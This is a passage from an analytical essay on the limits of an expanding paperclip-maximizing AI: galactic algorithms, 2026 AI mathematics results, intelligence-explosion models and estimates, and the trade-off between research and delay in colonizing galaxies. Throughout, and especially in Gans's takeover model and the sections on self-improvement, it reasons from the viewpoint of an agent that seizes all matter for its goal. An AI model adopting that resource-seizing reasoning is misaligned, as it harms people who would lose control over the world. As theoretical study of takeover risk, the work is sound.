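The same difficulty affects many real discoveries. Computer scientists call an algorithm "galactic" if it is faster than the alternatives only on inputs too large to occur in practice. For some years, the fastest known way to multiply two *n*-digit numbers was a method that David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published in 2019, which takes about *n* log *n* steps. Their original proof applied only to numbers with at least 2 to the power 1729¹² digits, too many to store in a billion galaxies. Vitalik Buterin (2026) finds in *What AI math is like* that most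 algorithms AI has recently discovered also appear to be galactic. An agent that owns a billion galaxies could use a few algorithms that we can't, but not these.

### The Fourier transform

The events of 2026 let us follow one search for a better algorithm to its end. The Fourier transform splits a signal into its component frequencies, and every MRI scanner and mobile phone relies on it (Maier, 2026, *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*). Computing it the obvious way takes about *N*² operations for *N* samples. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast Fourier transform, which takes about *N* log *N*, and for sixty years nobody knew how to improve on that by more than a constant factor.

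On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a method for computing the Fourier transform in less than the standard *n* log *n* time. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, gives the new running time as *n* times the 0.9999999999999 power of log *n*, "give or take some 9's". For 2³⁶ samples, or about 69 billion, that saves less than one operation in a trillion, even if both methods have the same constant factors. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called the method faster in a "VERY theoretical sense".

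Seven weeks later OpenAI settled the question for linear circuits, the standard theoretical model. Each step in this model multiplies each of two available numbers by any constant and adds the results. OpenAI proved that every such circuit needs at least some constant times *N*√(log *N*) steps, and that *N*(log *N*)^(1/2 + ε) steps are enough for any ε > 0.

For 2³⁶ samples, log₂ *N* is 36 and its square root is 6, so if we ignore constants the gain over the old method is at most sixfold. A longer horizon adds little, since even one sample for each of the agent's 10⁵⁰ kilograms of matter would raise the gain to only about thirteenfold.

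A sixfold gain could be well worth having. If Fourier transforms take up one part in a hundred thousand of the agent's resources, doing them with a sixth of the effort would free about eight parts in a million, or more than 8,000 galaxies out of a billion. The agent should be willing to do a lot of mathematics for that. But it can collect the gain only once, and because of the lower bound, it should then stop looking for a better power of the logarithm.

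Some work would remain. The theorem doesn't determine the constants, and Maier points out that the model leaves out the time spent moving data to and from memory, which takes up most of the running time on real computers. Engineers could keep adapting the method to new hardware, but their gains are limited too, since they can't save more than the calculation already uses.

The last point applies to all of the agent's mathematics. Suppose it spends a fraction *κ* of its resources on calculation, and its methods of production have a shortfall of *s*. Perfect mathematics could at most make calculation free and close the whole shortfall, which would multiply output by

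1/((1 − *κ*)(1 − *s*))

If both fractions are one percent, that comes to a gain of about two percent. There may be infinitely many useful theorems, but their benefits can't add up to more than this, so all except a finite number must be too small to pay for. (Better algorithms would also let the agent think faster, but that helps production only through the same two fractions.)

The argument is weaker early on, when *s* is large, and it would be weaker throughout if the agent had to spend much of its energy on calculation. The agent probably wouldn't have to, because factories that do the same thing can share one plan.

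### Conjectured limits and proved ones

An agent that relied on expert opinion about what algorithms can achieve would have made several mistakes in 2026. Most experts believed that *n* log *n* was the best possible time for multiplying numbers. OpenAI's October release included a faster method, and Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, observed that most of the other results in the release "were at least supposed to be true". Later that month OpenAI disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that any method for solving a basic kind of logic puzzle must, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Many claims about what computers can't do quickly had depended on this conjecture, although Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) explains that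 the result doesn't provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem.

Experts were also too optimistic about how fast matrices can be multiplied. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2. Aaronson was more surprised that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2, having expected that to be nearly as hard as solving the field's most famous open problem.

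These cases suggest that the agent should take the possibility of a surprise seriously as long as a limit is only a conjecture. A proof can rule out a better method, but only within the model it assumes. An agent with a fixed goal would value such a proof only for the searching it saves. For most practical problems, nobody has proved a lower bound close to the best known method, so the agent would often have to stop without such a proof, once it had failed enough times to think another attempt wasn't worth making.

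### Limits on approximation

For many planning problems, there may be no fast method that always gets close to the best answer. Suppose some pairs of the agent's factories interfere with each other's radio signals, and the agent wants to assign each factory to one of two channels so that as many of these pairs as possible are on different channels. Mathematicians call this problem Max-Cut. A method from the 1990s always separates at least 87.8 percent as many pairs as the best assignment would.

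Whether a fast method could guarantee more depended on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Roughly, as Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains, it states that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if you would settle for a poor approximation. OpenAI published a proof in October 2026. It follows that beating 87.8 percent in every case is "NP-hard", or at least as hard as every problem whose answers are quick to check. Even slightly beating the standard technique on many other optimization problems is also NP-hard. Nearly all experts think no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody had proved it by early December 2026.

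Such a limit gives the agent a strong reason to stop looking for a fast method that always does better. But it leaves a gap of up to 12 percent that general methods can't reliably close, and an agent might keep working on individual cases to recover some of it. If there were a new puzzle of this kind in every galaxy, the agent would always have more to do. This is a better argument for endless mathematics than undecidability is, because the puzzles are finite and the answers would affect production.

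The theorem is about the worst cases, so how much the agent could gain depends on how hard its actual cases are. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is also NP-hard, yet researchers have found a route through 1.9 million of the world's cities and towns that is provably within about 0.05 percent of the shortest. The agent can also avoid many hard cases by deciding where to put its factories, or by giving them a third radio channel. For the cases that remain, it would seldom need a new theorem, because it could run its best existing program on each galaxy's map until another hour of computing used more energy than it was likely to save.

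## Where self-improvement levels off

An agent that finds a problem too hard can build itself a better mind and try again. Research into better minds is unusual because it makes later research easier, including research into still better minds. The agent might become vastly more intelligent before diminishing returns slow it down if each improvement makes the next one easy enough to find, but it might soon decide that its mind is good enough if each improvement is much harder than the last.

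### Returns on reinvested thinking

In 1965 I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that this depends on how much thinking ability an AI gains from the thinking it puts into improving itself. He compares the process to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. If each had led to slightly fewer than one, the reaction would have leveled off.

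Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. In a "fizzle", returns grow only as the logarithm of the effort. An AI that invested a million units of thinking would get back about 20, and reinvesting those 20 would add only 0.00003. In "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the growth of the world economy, and no single system matters much. In an "explosion", one AI improves its own software and hardware so quickly that it outpaces everyone else. One of his arguments for the explosion is that evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Minds were apparently not becoming drastically harder to improve as they approached our level, though this can't show how far beyond our level the trend continues.

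A simple model shows what is at stake. Let *R* be all the research the agent has done on its own mind, and let its ability be *S* = *R*ʳ, so that one percent more research brings about *r* percent more ability. Suppose also that *R* grows at the rate *S*, because an abler agent does research faster. To double its ability, the agent must multiply *R* by 2^(1/*r*), but each time it works twice as fast as it did before. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the rest go as follows:

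| *r* | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Thirty doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 years | 512 years | About a billion years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 30 years |
| 2 | 0.71 years | 16 days | 3.4 years |

Thirty doublings make the agent a billion times as able. The difference between the rows is enormous for people wondering if they will have time to react to a more powerful AI. It matters less to a paperclip maximizer with billions of years ahead of it, which could reach the same level in any row. A low *r* might even make it continue its research for longer.

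### Why runaway growth has to end

With *r* = 2, the agent's ability in the model becomes infinite after about 3.4 years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, an AI has to finish designing and building a better system before that system can start on the next. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, however short, the agent can complete only finitely many rounds by a given date, so its ability stays finite no matter how much each round adds.

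In 1985, Ray Solomonoff described a case where self-improvement would not level off. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If this pattern continues, speed becomes infinite after four years. This requires the time between generations to shrink towards zero, but training a leading AI model can now take three months or more, and Ord thinks every part of the process will run into some delay that nobody can remove. He expects growth to speed up while AI takes over the work from people, settle into a very fast exponential, and finally flatten as the AI approaches a ceiling.

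The ceiling also forces *r* down. An agent that has passed half of its maximum ability can't double it again. Doubling its total research must therefore less than double its ability, which means that *r* is below 1 on average from then on. For example, let *S*\* be the maximum and *R*₀ the amount of research that gets the agent halfway there, and suppose that

*S* = *S*\* × *R*² / (*R*² + *R*₀²)

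Then *r* = 2(1 − *S*/*S*\*), so *r* starts at 2, falls to 1 at half the maximum and is 0.2 at 90 percent of the maximum. The agent reaches 90 percent at three times *R*₀, 99 percent at about ten times *R*₀ and 99.9 percent at about 32 times *R*₀. Growth can therefore be explosive for a period and still taper off, and the explosive period would make the taper come sooner.

### Estimates of *r*

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the number of researchers in several fields with the pace of progress in each. Their best-known finding is that sustaining Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s.

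This figure implies a high *r*, although people often cite it as evidence against an intelligence explosion. An 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, and over the same period the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about five doublings in transistor count, which makes *r* about 5, even though ideas for better chips became harder to find. For the American economy as a whole, the paper's figures imply an *r* of only about a third.

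Neither number applies directly to an AI improving its own software. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bloom's measure of research includes spending on equipment as well as people. An AI with a fixed stock of computers would get less from the same increase in thinking alone.

Estimates of *r* for software cluster around 1. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* examined several kinds of program and estimated about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research group Forethought, reviewed such evidence and found it plausible that *r* is above 1 for AI software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, simulated AI progress with *r* ranging from 0.4 to 3.6 and a middle value of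 1.2. In about 60 percent of simulations, more than three years' worth of AI progress happened in less than one year, and in about 20 percent, more than ten years' worth did.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the most recent estimates of *r*. For each of three areas of AI research, it compares growth in the number of publishing authors with the reduction in computing that the resulting methods needed for training. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but two of the three 90 percent intervals include values well below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

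Chan and colleagues work out what these estimates would mean if AI did all the research. They start with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as now. Two months later it would be infinitely fast, so the calculation must break down before then. They also assume that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery, while economists usually assume it less than doubles the pace because researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the pace, the same *r* would give a tenfold speed-up after about 23 months.

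The estimates could be wrong in either direction. Over the period they cover, companies were buying far more computers, so some of the progress credited to clever ideas may have come from the hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training. Ho and Whitfill call the existing data and models flawed.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) finds in its baseline estimate that thinking can replace computing power, which would let a growing number of AI researchers make progress with a fixed stock of computers. But the data suggest it can't if experiments have to grow in step with the largest AI models. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell also argues that millions of AI researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing up their work and combining the results.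 These obstacles could slow an AI considerably in its first few years. But a paperclip maximizer that controls a galaxy could build more computers, and it has time to wait for the experiments.

None of these studies measures *r* close to a ceiling, and nobody knows how far away the ceiling is. Davidson and Houlden put it roughly 6 to 16 factors of ten above the software that first automates AI research, where each factor of ten is about a year of progress at the recent pace. They got this range by asking various people how far AI could improve on the efficiency of the human brain. Davidson has since called these estimates "especially speculative" and agreed that the range should probably be much wider.

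### What the present pace can tell us

AI's ability to do research is improving very quickly. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In March 2025 it was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 percent early in the year. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

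These figures suggest that the feedback in the model may be starting, but they give almost no information about where it ends. On a typical S-shaped curve, growth slows in proportion to the share of the ceiling a system has reached. At one percent of the ceiling, growth is one percent slower, so a doubling that would otherwise take 3.6 months takes about a day longer. No current measurement is precise enough to detect that difference. The data would therefore fit a ceiling a hundred times above today's models or one a billion times above them.

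The choice of measure also makes this harder. Ord points out that a model could reach an infinite time horizon just by becoming perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Suppose a model has the same chance of failing in each hour of work. If its time horizon is one hour, it gets through an hour without failing 50 percent of the time. If its time horizon is 27 hours, it does so 97.5 percent of the time, and doubling the horizon again raises this only to 98.7 percent. The time horizon can therefore keep doubling forever as reliability approaches 100 percent. A model that is perfectly reliable at these tasks might still be bad at learning from few examples or at coming up with ideas that the test doesn't require.

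### Physical, formal and informational ceilings

The highest ceilings come from physics. Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, which is proportional to the temperature. At room temperature it is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's AI chips use somewhat under a trillionth of a joule for each arithmetic operation, enough to erase more than a hundred million bits at Landauer's limit. A single operation does erase many bits, but there is clearly a lot of room for improvement. (A computer that avoided erasing anything could in principle do better still.)

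This limit would barely constrain an agent that makes iron by fusion. Each kilogram of hydrogen it converts releases enough energy to erase about 3 × 10³⁷ bits at the temperature of deep space, and the agent gets this energy as a by-product of making paperclips. Thinking reduces production mainly by tying up matter in computers and making the agent wait for answers.

Physics also limits how fast a computer can run. Hans Bremermann calculated in 1962 that a kilogram of matter could process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits per second. In 2000, Seth Lloyd calculated that an "ultimate laptop", a one-kilogram computer that turns all its mass into energy for computing, would perform about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second at a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees. That is more than 10³⁵ times as fast as an AI chip today. But 10³⁵ is only about 120 doublings, so at one doubling a year the agent would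 reach the limit in little more than a century.

A second kind of ceiling follows from how one defines intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure in 2007. It scores an agent π by how well it does in every computable environment μ:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−*K*(μ)) *V*(π, μ)

Here *K*(μ) is the environment's complexity, defined as in Solomonoff's bound, so simple environments count for more, and *V*(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. The weights add up to at most 1, so the score can't exceed 1. AIXI, the theoretical agent that may stop exploring, gets the highest score any agent can get. So intelligence has a maximum, on one reasonable definition. This doesn't help much in deciding when a real agent should stop improving itself, because no computer can run AIXI, and a paperclip maximizer cares only about the environment it is in.

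The third kind of ceiling is a lack of information. Sebastian Benthall argued in "Don't Fear the Reaper" (2017) that better reasoning can't overcome the limits of an AI's data. Given some prior beliefs and some evidence, the rules of probability determine the best possible prediction. Better software can get closer to that prediction or reach it with less computing, but it can't improve on it. For example, even a superintelligence would need around 250,000 flips of a coin with an unknown bias to estimate the chance of heads to within about a tenth of a percentage point, and halving the error would take four times as many.

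The history of AI partly supports Benthall's argument. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might come from better data. But an AI can generate its own data in some subjects, such as mathematics and programming, where models now learn a great deal by attempting problems and checking the answers. An agent can also build better instruments, or examine the coin instead of flipping it. Benthall's argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI could become all-knowing in a sealed room, but a paperclip maximizer isn't confined to one and can collect data for as long as the answers are worth having.

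Ord adds some lower limits that an agent might reach first. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible program. An intelligence explosion could also stall because of a limitation in the AI that started it. At that point, further research would appear to achieve nothing, though a different approach might still bring large gains. An agent that mistook the limit of its approach for the limit of intelligence would stop too soon, much as a paperclip maximizer in 1894 would have given up on making iron.

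Making a mind bigger also doesn't always make it better. A signal would take about 100,000 years to cross a mind that spanned the Milky Way, so the agent would probably do most of its thinking in much smaller pieces.

### Thorstad's case against runaway growth

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen. In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024), he argues that a claim as striking as sustained accelerating growth needs strong evidence, which its supporters haven't produced. He gives several reasons to expect slower growth, including that good ideas become harder to find, that a single stage that resists improvement can hold up the whole process, and that chips are running into physical limits. He adds that large increases in computing power have often brought only modest gains in performance. In chess, for example, exponentially faster computers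 have raised ratings roughly linearly.

The figures for Moore's law are only a partial answer to the first point. Progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find, provided *r* is above 1, but the estimates for software are too uncertain to rule out an *r* below 1. On the second point, Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will be hard to automate.

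Ord replies that chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Progress that is linear in ratings is therefore exponential in odds. Neither scale is the correct one, so linear progress in ratings isn't by itself evidence of diminishing returns. Likewise, optimists can't cite an exponential curve without explaining why its scale is the one that matters.

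Thorstad may well be right that AI won't far surpass us within a few years. But his arguments concern how fast AI can improve much more than how capable it can eventually become, and even with an *r* of 0.5 a paperclip maximizer could become a billion times as able in a billion years. Whether it would choose to do so is a separate question, which it would decide by measuring its ability in the paperclips it could make.

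### When more intelligence adds no paperclips

A child who has mastered tic-tac-toe can draw every game against a superintelligence. The superintelligence could still become more intelligent, but that would not help it win. A paperclip maximizer could likewise stop improving its mind long before it became as intelligent as possible.

*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a forum post, compares intelligence to a searchlight. A brighter light reveals more only if the next discovery isn't too much further away. If each increase in intelligence takes far more computing and time than it is worth, a rational agent would do better to pursue its goal with its current intelligence or buy better sensors. One commenter adds that designing circuits and managing memory involve NP-hard problems, so progress on them might soon slow. Another replies that an AI could keep improving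 by solving easier problems.

The agent would need to estimate what the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) calls the "marginal returns to intelligence". How much AI can speed up a field depends on the share of the work it does, how well it does that work and how much the remaining bottlenecks limit progress. If experiments take a tenth of a project's time and thinking takes the rest, infinitely fast thinking makes the project at most ten times as fast.

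The stopping point can be roughly estimated. Suppose the agent has 10⁵⁰ kilograms of matter and a shortfall of 10 percent, and that each doubling of its ability halves the shortfall. The first doubling is worth 5 percent of the matter, or 50 million galaxies out of a billion. The thirtieth is worth about a tenth of a galaxy, and the sixtieth about four Suns. Suppose also that the first doubling uses a thousand tonnes of matter, and each later one uses twice as much as the one before.

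The agent should then stop after 71 doublings, because the seventy-second would use slightly more matter than it saved. The whole program would use slightly more matter than Jupiter contains, a tiny share of the matter in a billion galaxies. If ability rose in proportion to computing speed, the agent would also stop far short of the 120 or so doublings that physics might allow. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. Even if each doubling used ten times as much matter as the last, the agent would make 33.

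Intelligence might also help in ways the shortfall doesn't measure, such as by letting the agent notice that its whole plan rests on a mistake. An agent that met unfamiliar rivals might want to be much smarter than it needed to be to run its factories. If it had no such use for more intelligence, it might even reduce what it had, as a sea squirt does when it settles in one place and absorbs much of its larval brain.

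### An agent that fears what it builds

An agent might also stop improving itself because improvement is dangerous. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) uses economic theory to examine whether a paperclip AI would take over the world. In the model, an agent can seize everything held by those with less power.

Gans first considers an AI that invests resources in technology to make more resources usable. The AI keeps investing until one more unit of investment would make only one more unit usable. Suppose that investing *x* tonnes gives it access to 20√*x* tonnes in all. It should invest 100 tonnes, which gives it access to 200 and leaves 100 for paperclips. If it invested 121 tonnes, it would have access to 220, leaving only 99. So even without any danger, this AI would stop while there was still matter it could not use.

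Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs that specialize in particular tasks. To gain power quickly, the paperclip AI would have to switch on an AI whose goal is to gain power. That AI would become stronger than the paperclip AI, take everything and use it to gain more power. The paperclip AI would foresee this and refuse to switch it on. It would face the same problem as the people who feared switching on the paperclip AI.

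But the paperclip AI in this model is still willing to improve itself by switching on AIs that do research, because they don't gather power and it can withhold resources from them. Gans's argument is therefore about why such an AI might remain harmless, and if anything it implies plenty of research. The distinction between AIs that do research and AIs that gather power may not hold, though, because a research AI much smarter than its owner might find ways to gain power that the owner never thought of. Gans also concedes that the argument fails if an AI can improve its own mind directly while keeping its goal, which Omohundro and Bostrom expect it to try to do.

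If the agent can't be certain that a smarter successor will still want paperclips, that doubt limits self-improvement. Suppose a successor would raise output by a fraction *g*, but has a probability *d* of turning against the goal and producing nothing. The agent should build it only if (1 − *d*)(1 + *g*) is greater than 1, which requires *d* to be less than *g*/(1 + *g*). The agent should accept any risk below one half for a successor that would double output, but no more than about one chance in a million for one that would add a millionth. As the gains from a better mind shrink, each new design has to be safer than the last to be worth building. An agent that couldn't make its designs safe enough would keep its existing mind, even if a better one would take almost no matter to build.

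## When research stops paying for the delay it causes

Research takes time as well as matter. While an agent works on a better factory, the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of its reach. At some point, another year of study will improve production by less than the agent loses by waiting.

### What a year of delay costs

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) made the general argument about delay using human lives instead of paperclips. He estimated that each second of delay in colonizing our supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about 10²⁹ lives, because the energy of its stars goes unused when it could power computers running simulated people. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and a short delay wastes only a tiny fraction of what they offer. By his estimate, raising the chance of ever colonizing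 the universe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, and Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates how much of the reachable universe is lost with each year of delay. Light that leaves here today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. Beyond that, space expands too fast for the light ever to arrive. If the light leaves a year later, the limit is one light-year closer. The volume of a sphere is proportional to the cube of its radius, so the reachable volume shrinks by three parts in 16.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The sphere holds about 20 billion galaxies, and about three of them become unreachable each year. Waiting a million years loses 0.02 percent of them, and a billion years about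 20 percent.

These percentages are nearly the same for slower probes, down to about 2 percent of the speed of light, but the totals are much smaller. At 37 percent of the speed of light, an agent could reach only about a billion galaxies and would lose one about every five years.

Ord's figures assume that the density of dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, stays constant. Observations fit this assumption, but they don't rule out the alternatives. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on how many galaxies the agent could reach, and it would lose less by waiting. If dark energy grew denser, the expansion could eventually tear even atoms apart, and the agent would have to hurry.

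The stars also burn hydrogen while the agent waits, but this matters less than it might seem because the agent can still turn the resulting helium into iron.

### The stopping rule

Suppose that the agent has to finish its research before it launches anything. Let *s*(*t*) be its shortfall after *t* years of research. Its final output is then roughly proportional to

(1 − *s*(*t*)) × (1 − 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ *t*)

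The agent should delay the launch as long as another year of research would raise final output by more than about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Suppose the shortfall starts at one half and halves every year. The first year of research gains 0.25 of the maximum output, the second gains 0.125, and so on. The thirty-first year gains about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the thirty-second only 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the agent should launch after 31 years.

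If progress is slower, so that the shortfall in year *t* is 1/(2*t*), each halving takes twice as long as the one before. A year of research gains about 1/(2*t*²), which drops to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ when *t* is 50,000. By then the agent has a shortfall of one part in 100,000 and has lost the same fraction of its galaxies.

Even slower progress gives longer delays:

| How the shortfall falls from one half | Research pays for | Shortfall at launch | Galaxies lost by waiting |
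|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every year | 31 years | 0.00000002 percent | 0.0000006 percent |
| As 1/*t* | 50,000 years | 0.001 percent | 0.001 percent |
| As 1/√*t* | 1.2 million years | 0.05 percent | 0.02 percent |
| As 1/(1 + ln *t*) | 9 million years | 3 percent | 0.2 percent |

The launch time depends far more on the shape of the curve than on where it starts. Reducing the initial shortfall from 50 percent to 5 percent would move the launch from year 31 to year 27 in the first case, and from about year 50,000 to about year 16,000 in the second.

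Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Rescher's account of science suggests that each discovery closes the same share of the remaining gap but takes a fixed multiple of the effort that the last one took. If so, a laboratory of constant size would produce a curve like one of those in the middle two rows. An agent that kept improving its own mind might do better. But even 9 million years is short compared with the 30 billion years that Ord calculates it would take to reach half of the available galaxies at the speed of light.

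The agent shouldn't apply the rule too literally, because research doesn't advance by the same amount every year. A project that takes a thousand years and then raises output by one part in a million gains nothing for the first 999 years, but its average gain is 10⁻⁹ a year, five times what the delay loses. Likewise, a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to use dark matter, which would multiply output by six, would justify a delay of up to 25 million years if the agent had to know the answer before it left.

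### What the agent has to know before it leaves

But the agent can usually launch its probes before it knows the answer and keep working at home. Bostrom points out that a single successful self-reproducing probe would be enough to start colonizing the universe. Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that launching probes towards the entire reachable universe would be relatively simple for a civilization that already spanned the stars. The launch would therefore leave plenty of resources for research.

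Their results could follow by radio or laser and would overtake the probes. At 90 percent of the speed of light, a probe takes about 111 million years longer than light to reach a galaxy a billion light-years away. Anything the agent discovers at home in the first 111 million years after launch can get there before the probe. That period is longer than any of the delays in the table. If a result arrives later, the probe can wait for it.

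So research on making paperclips gives the agent little reason to delay. Research on the probes gives it more reason, because the amount of matter within reach grows as the cube of the probes' speed. Doubling the speed gives the agent eight times as much matter. A year's work on propulsion is worth the delay if it makes the probes faster by just one part in 15 billion. The gains from this research are also limited, however, since an agent whose probes already travel at 99 percent of the speed of light can gain only about 3 percent more matter by making them faster.

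### The wait calculation

People planning a voyage to another star face a similar choice. If they leave now, a faster ship may overtake them, but if they always wait for a faster ship, they never leave. Kennedy (2006) showed in *Interstellar Travel* that there is a best time to leave if progress is steady.

Centauri Dreams, a blog about interstellar flight, quotes his example of a trip to Barnard's Star, six light-years away. At 150 kilometers per second the journey would take 12,000 years. If achievable speeds double every century, travelers could wait 690 years, make the trip in 100 and arrive after 790. The exact optimum is slightly earlier. If *T* is the journey time today and speeds double every *h* years, travelers who wait *t* years arrive after

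*t* + *T* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Waiting another year shortens the journey by a fraction (ln 2)/*h*, or about 0.7 percent in this case. That saves more than a year only if the journey still takes more than 144 years. The travelers should therefore leave after about 638 years and arrive after 782, since leaving any later would delay their arrival.

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues had already applied the same mathematics to computers in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. If computing power at a given price doubles every 18 months, a calculation that would take less than 26 months should start at once. For one that would take 100 months, waiting about 35 months and then buying a new computer gives the result 39 months sooner than starting at once.

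Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, points out that speeds can't keep doubling near the speed of light, which shortens the period when waiting for a faster probe means arriving sooner. Heller estimates from the record of human vehicles since 1804 that top speeds have doubled every 15 years. If that continued, the best time to leave for Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, would be when probes could travel at about 20 percent of the speed of light. The best launch speed is higher for more distant targets and approaches the speed of light.

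A paperclip maximizer can launch probes at once and launch again whenever it has a much better design, an option that Kennedy's travelers may lack. It loses almost nothing if a faster probe overtakes a slower one. Slow probes can even help. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, finds it effective to expand nearby at a lower speed first, to gather the resources for reaching distant places at high speed. The agent can then use the wait calculation to work out which wave of probes will claim a given galaxy, but the calculation is not a reason to delay the first launch.

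All this assumes the agent has no rivals. Sandberg also considers a race between two groups that can see each other's actions, and finds that the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. An agent in such a race could lose nearly everything by studying too long, or by not studying enough to keep up.

### Leaving matter unconverted

The agent can correct only some of its early decisions. A probe that carries a receiver and a general-purpose workshop can build any design it receives, and can rebuild itself when it finds raw material. The agent can also melt down badly made paperclips and bend new ones, because making steel takes little energy compared with what fusion releases. But it can't easily speed up a probe that is already coasting between galaxies, or recover matter that a wasteful factory has blown into deep space.

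An irreversible decision can be worth postponing even if it already looks like a good one. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher developed this idea in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry developed it independently the same year. Their usual example is a valley that a developer could flood for a dam. If people leave the valley alone and later learn that the dam is worth more, they can still build it, but they can't restore a flooded valley. The OECD defines the "quasi-option value" of waiting as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only if the future is uncertain and waiting will bring new information.

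Suppose a factory can turn 100 kilograms of hydrogen into 90 kilograms of paperclips but loses the rest for good. Research has a one-in-ten chance of the agent finding a way to get 99 kilograms within a million years. Converting the hydrogen now yields 90 kilograms, while waiting for the research yields 90.9 on average, or 1 percent more.

The gain from waiting depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stresses that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If the agent can learn how to improve a factory only by running one, it would learn nothing by leaving all its hydrogen untouched. A commenter on Centauri Dreams notes that if everybody had waited for faster computers, nobody would have bought the slow ones whose sales paid for better technology. The agent should therefore run a few factories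 and leave most of its matter alone while it learns from them.

Hanemann's (1989) *Information and the concept of option value* shows that when the choice is between full development and none, this option value can't exceed the value of information in the whole decision. So once the agent has little left to discover, it has little reason to leave matter unconverted.

### How long the factories can wait

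The agent loses much less by waiting to convert matter than by waiting to launch its probes. Gravity holds each galaxy together, so once the probes reach a galaxy, the expansion of the universe doesn't carry its matter out of their reach. The main loss is that the paperclips exist for less time, which matters because Yudkowsky's version of the agent counts the seconds each paperclip exists.

Suppose a paperclip would last 100 trillion years, which is roughly how long Ord expects stars to keep forming, on the longer estimates. Making it a year later would lose one part in 10¹⁴ of that time. In the example, waiting a million years would lose one part in 100 million and gain 1 percent, so the agent should certainly wait.

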